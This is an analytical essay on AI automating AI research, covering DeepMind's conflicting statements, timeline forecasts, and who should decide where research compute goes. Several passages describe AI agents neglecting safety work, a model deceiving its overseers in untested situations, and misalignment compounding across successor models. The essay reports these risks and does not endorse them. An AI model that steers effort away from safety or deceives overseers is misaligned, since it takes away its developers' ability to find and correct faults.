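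Google DeepMind's accounts of how much AI speeds up its research appear to conflict. Its October safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), finds "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", though AI is automating some parts of it. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) adds that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. But on November 29 the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in its growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The laboratory had released four Gemini 4 models between October 13 and November 18.

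Both accounts could be true. Kavukcuoglu was using the term for AI that helps people design, train and debug its successors, and *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that he didn't claim the process runs on its own. AI's help could be a major reason progress keeps its usual pace while new ideas get harder to find. A laboratory can also release models more often without improving them faster. Still, the October report is the better evidence about pace because it was written to assess acceleration, unlike a chief executive's interview after a successful launch.

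Forecasters disagree about how fast AI will progress. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote that he now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Two weeks later, in a debate that Patel published, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040.

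AI's rapid progress in mathematics was a major reason Patel changed his mind. That progress is excellent evidence that $s$ can become very large, but much weaker evidence about $h$, because people chose the famous problems. Someone who thinks that choosing problems is a small or easily automated part of AI research should learn more from this progress than someone who thinks it is large and hard to automate. Even Erdil's 20% is a substantial chance of something so drastic within about two years.

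### Who decides what gets the effort?

If AI systems set the priorities, they would also decide how much effort goes to safety, to new capabilities and to making existing models cheaper. A system that favours whatever raises its scores would tend to neglect safety, where many important questions have no good score. For example, an agent can measure within hours how much faster a training method is, but it may be unable to measure whether a model would deceive its overseers in situations nobody has thought to test.

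The same bias could affect which kind of progress speeds up. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful in the rest of the economy. Only the narrow kind feeds back into AI research. An AI system that chose projects to speed up its own research could keep accelerating for some time while medicine or engineering gained relatively little.

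Anthropic expects that if AI develops its own successors, people will mostly shift to overseeing and checking the work, and the pace of progress will depend largely on how much computing power is available. It warns that today's rare cases of misalignment, in which a model acts against its developers' intentions, could compound as models build their successors. A system with slightly wrong priorities might then put too little effort into the research that would reveal the fault.

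People could keep the most important decisions without slowing research much. Suppose staff let agents choose individual projects but still decide how to divide computing between broad goals, and that these decisions make up 1% of the original work. With agents ten times as fast as people, research would go 9.2 times as fast as before, compared with 10 times if people did nothing. The slowdown grows as agents get faster, because research can't go more than 100 times as fast while people still do that 1%. But agents would have to be about 100 times as fast as people before keeping these decisions halved the speed of research.

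Restricting one use of computing is easier than making sure that the freed computing goes to something valuable for safety. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models after finding signs of dangerous hacking ability. In the training work it analysed, computing for Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the following week, but other models took up about 85% of what was freed. OpenAI concludes that restricted computing will naturally flow to other uses.

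Reserving a fixed share of the chips for safety would prevent that, but agents would still choose which projects used that share. They might use all of it to refine scores for known faults, as the agents in Anthropic's August study did when people gave them a list. The staff would need enough time and taste of their own to look beyond the agents' proposals and notice that a more serious problem was getting no attention.
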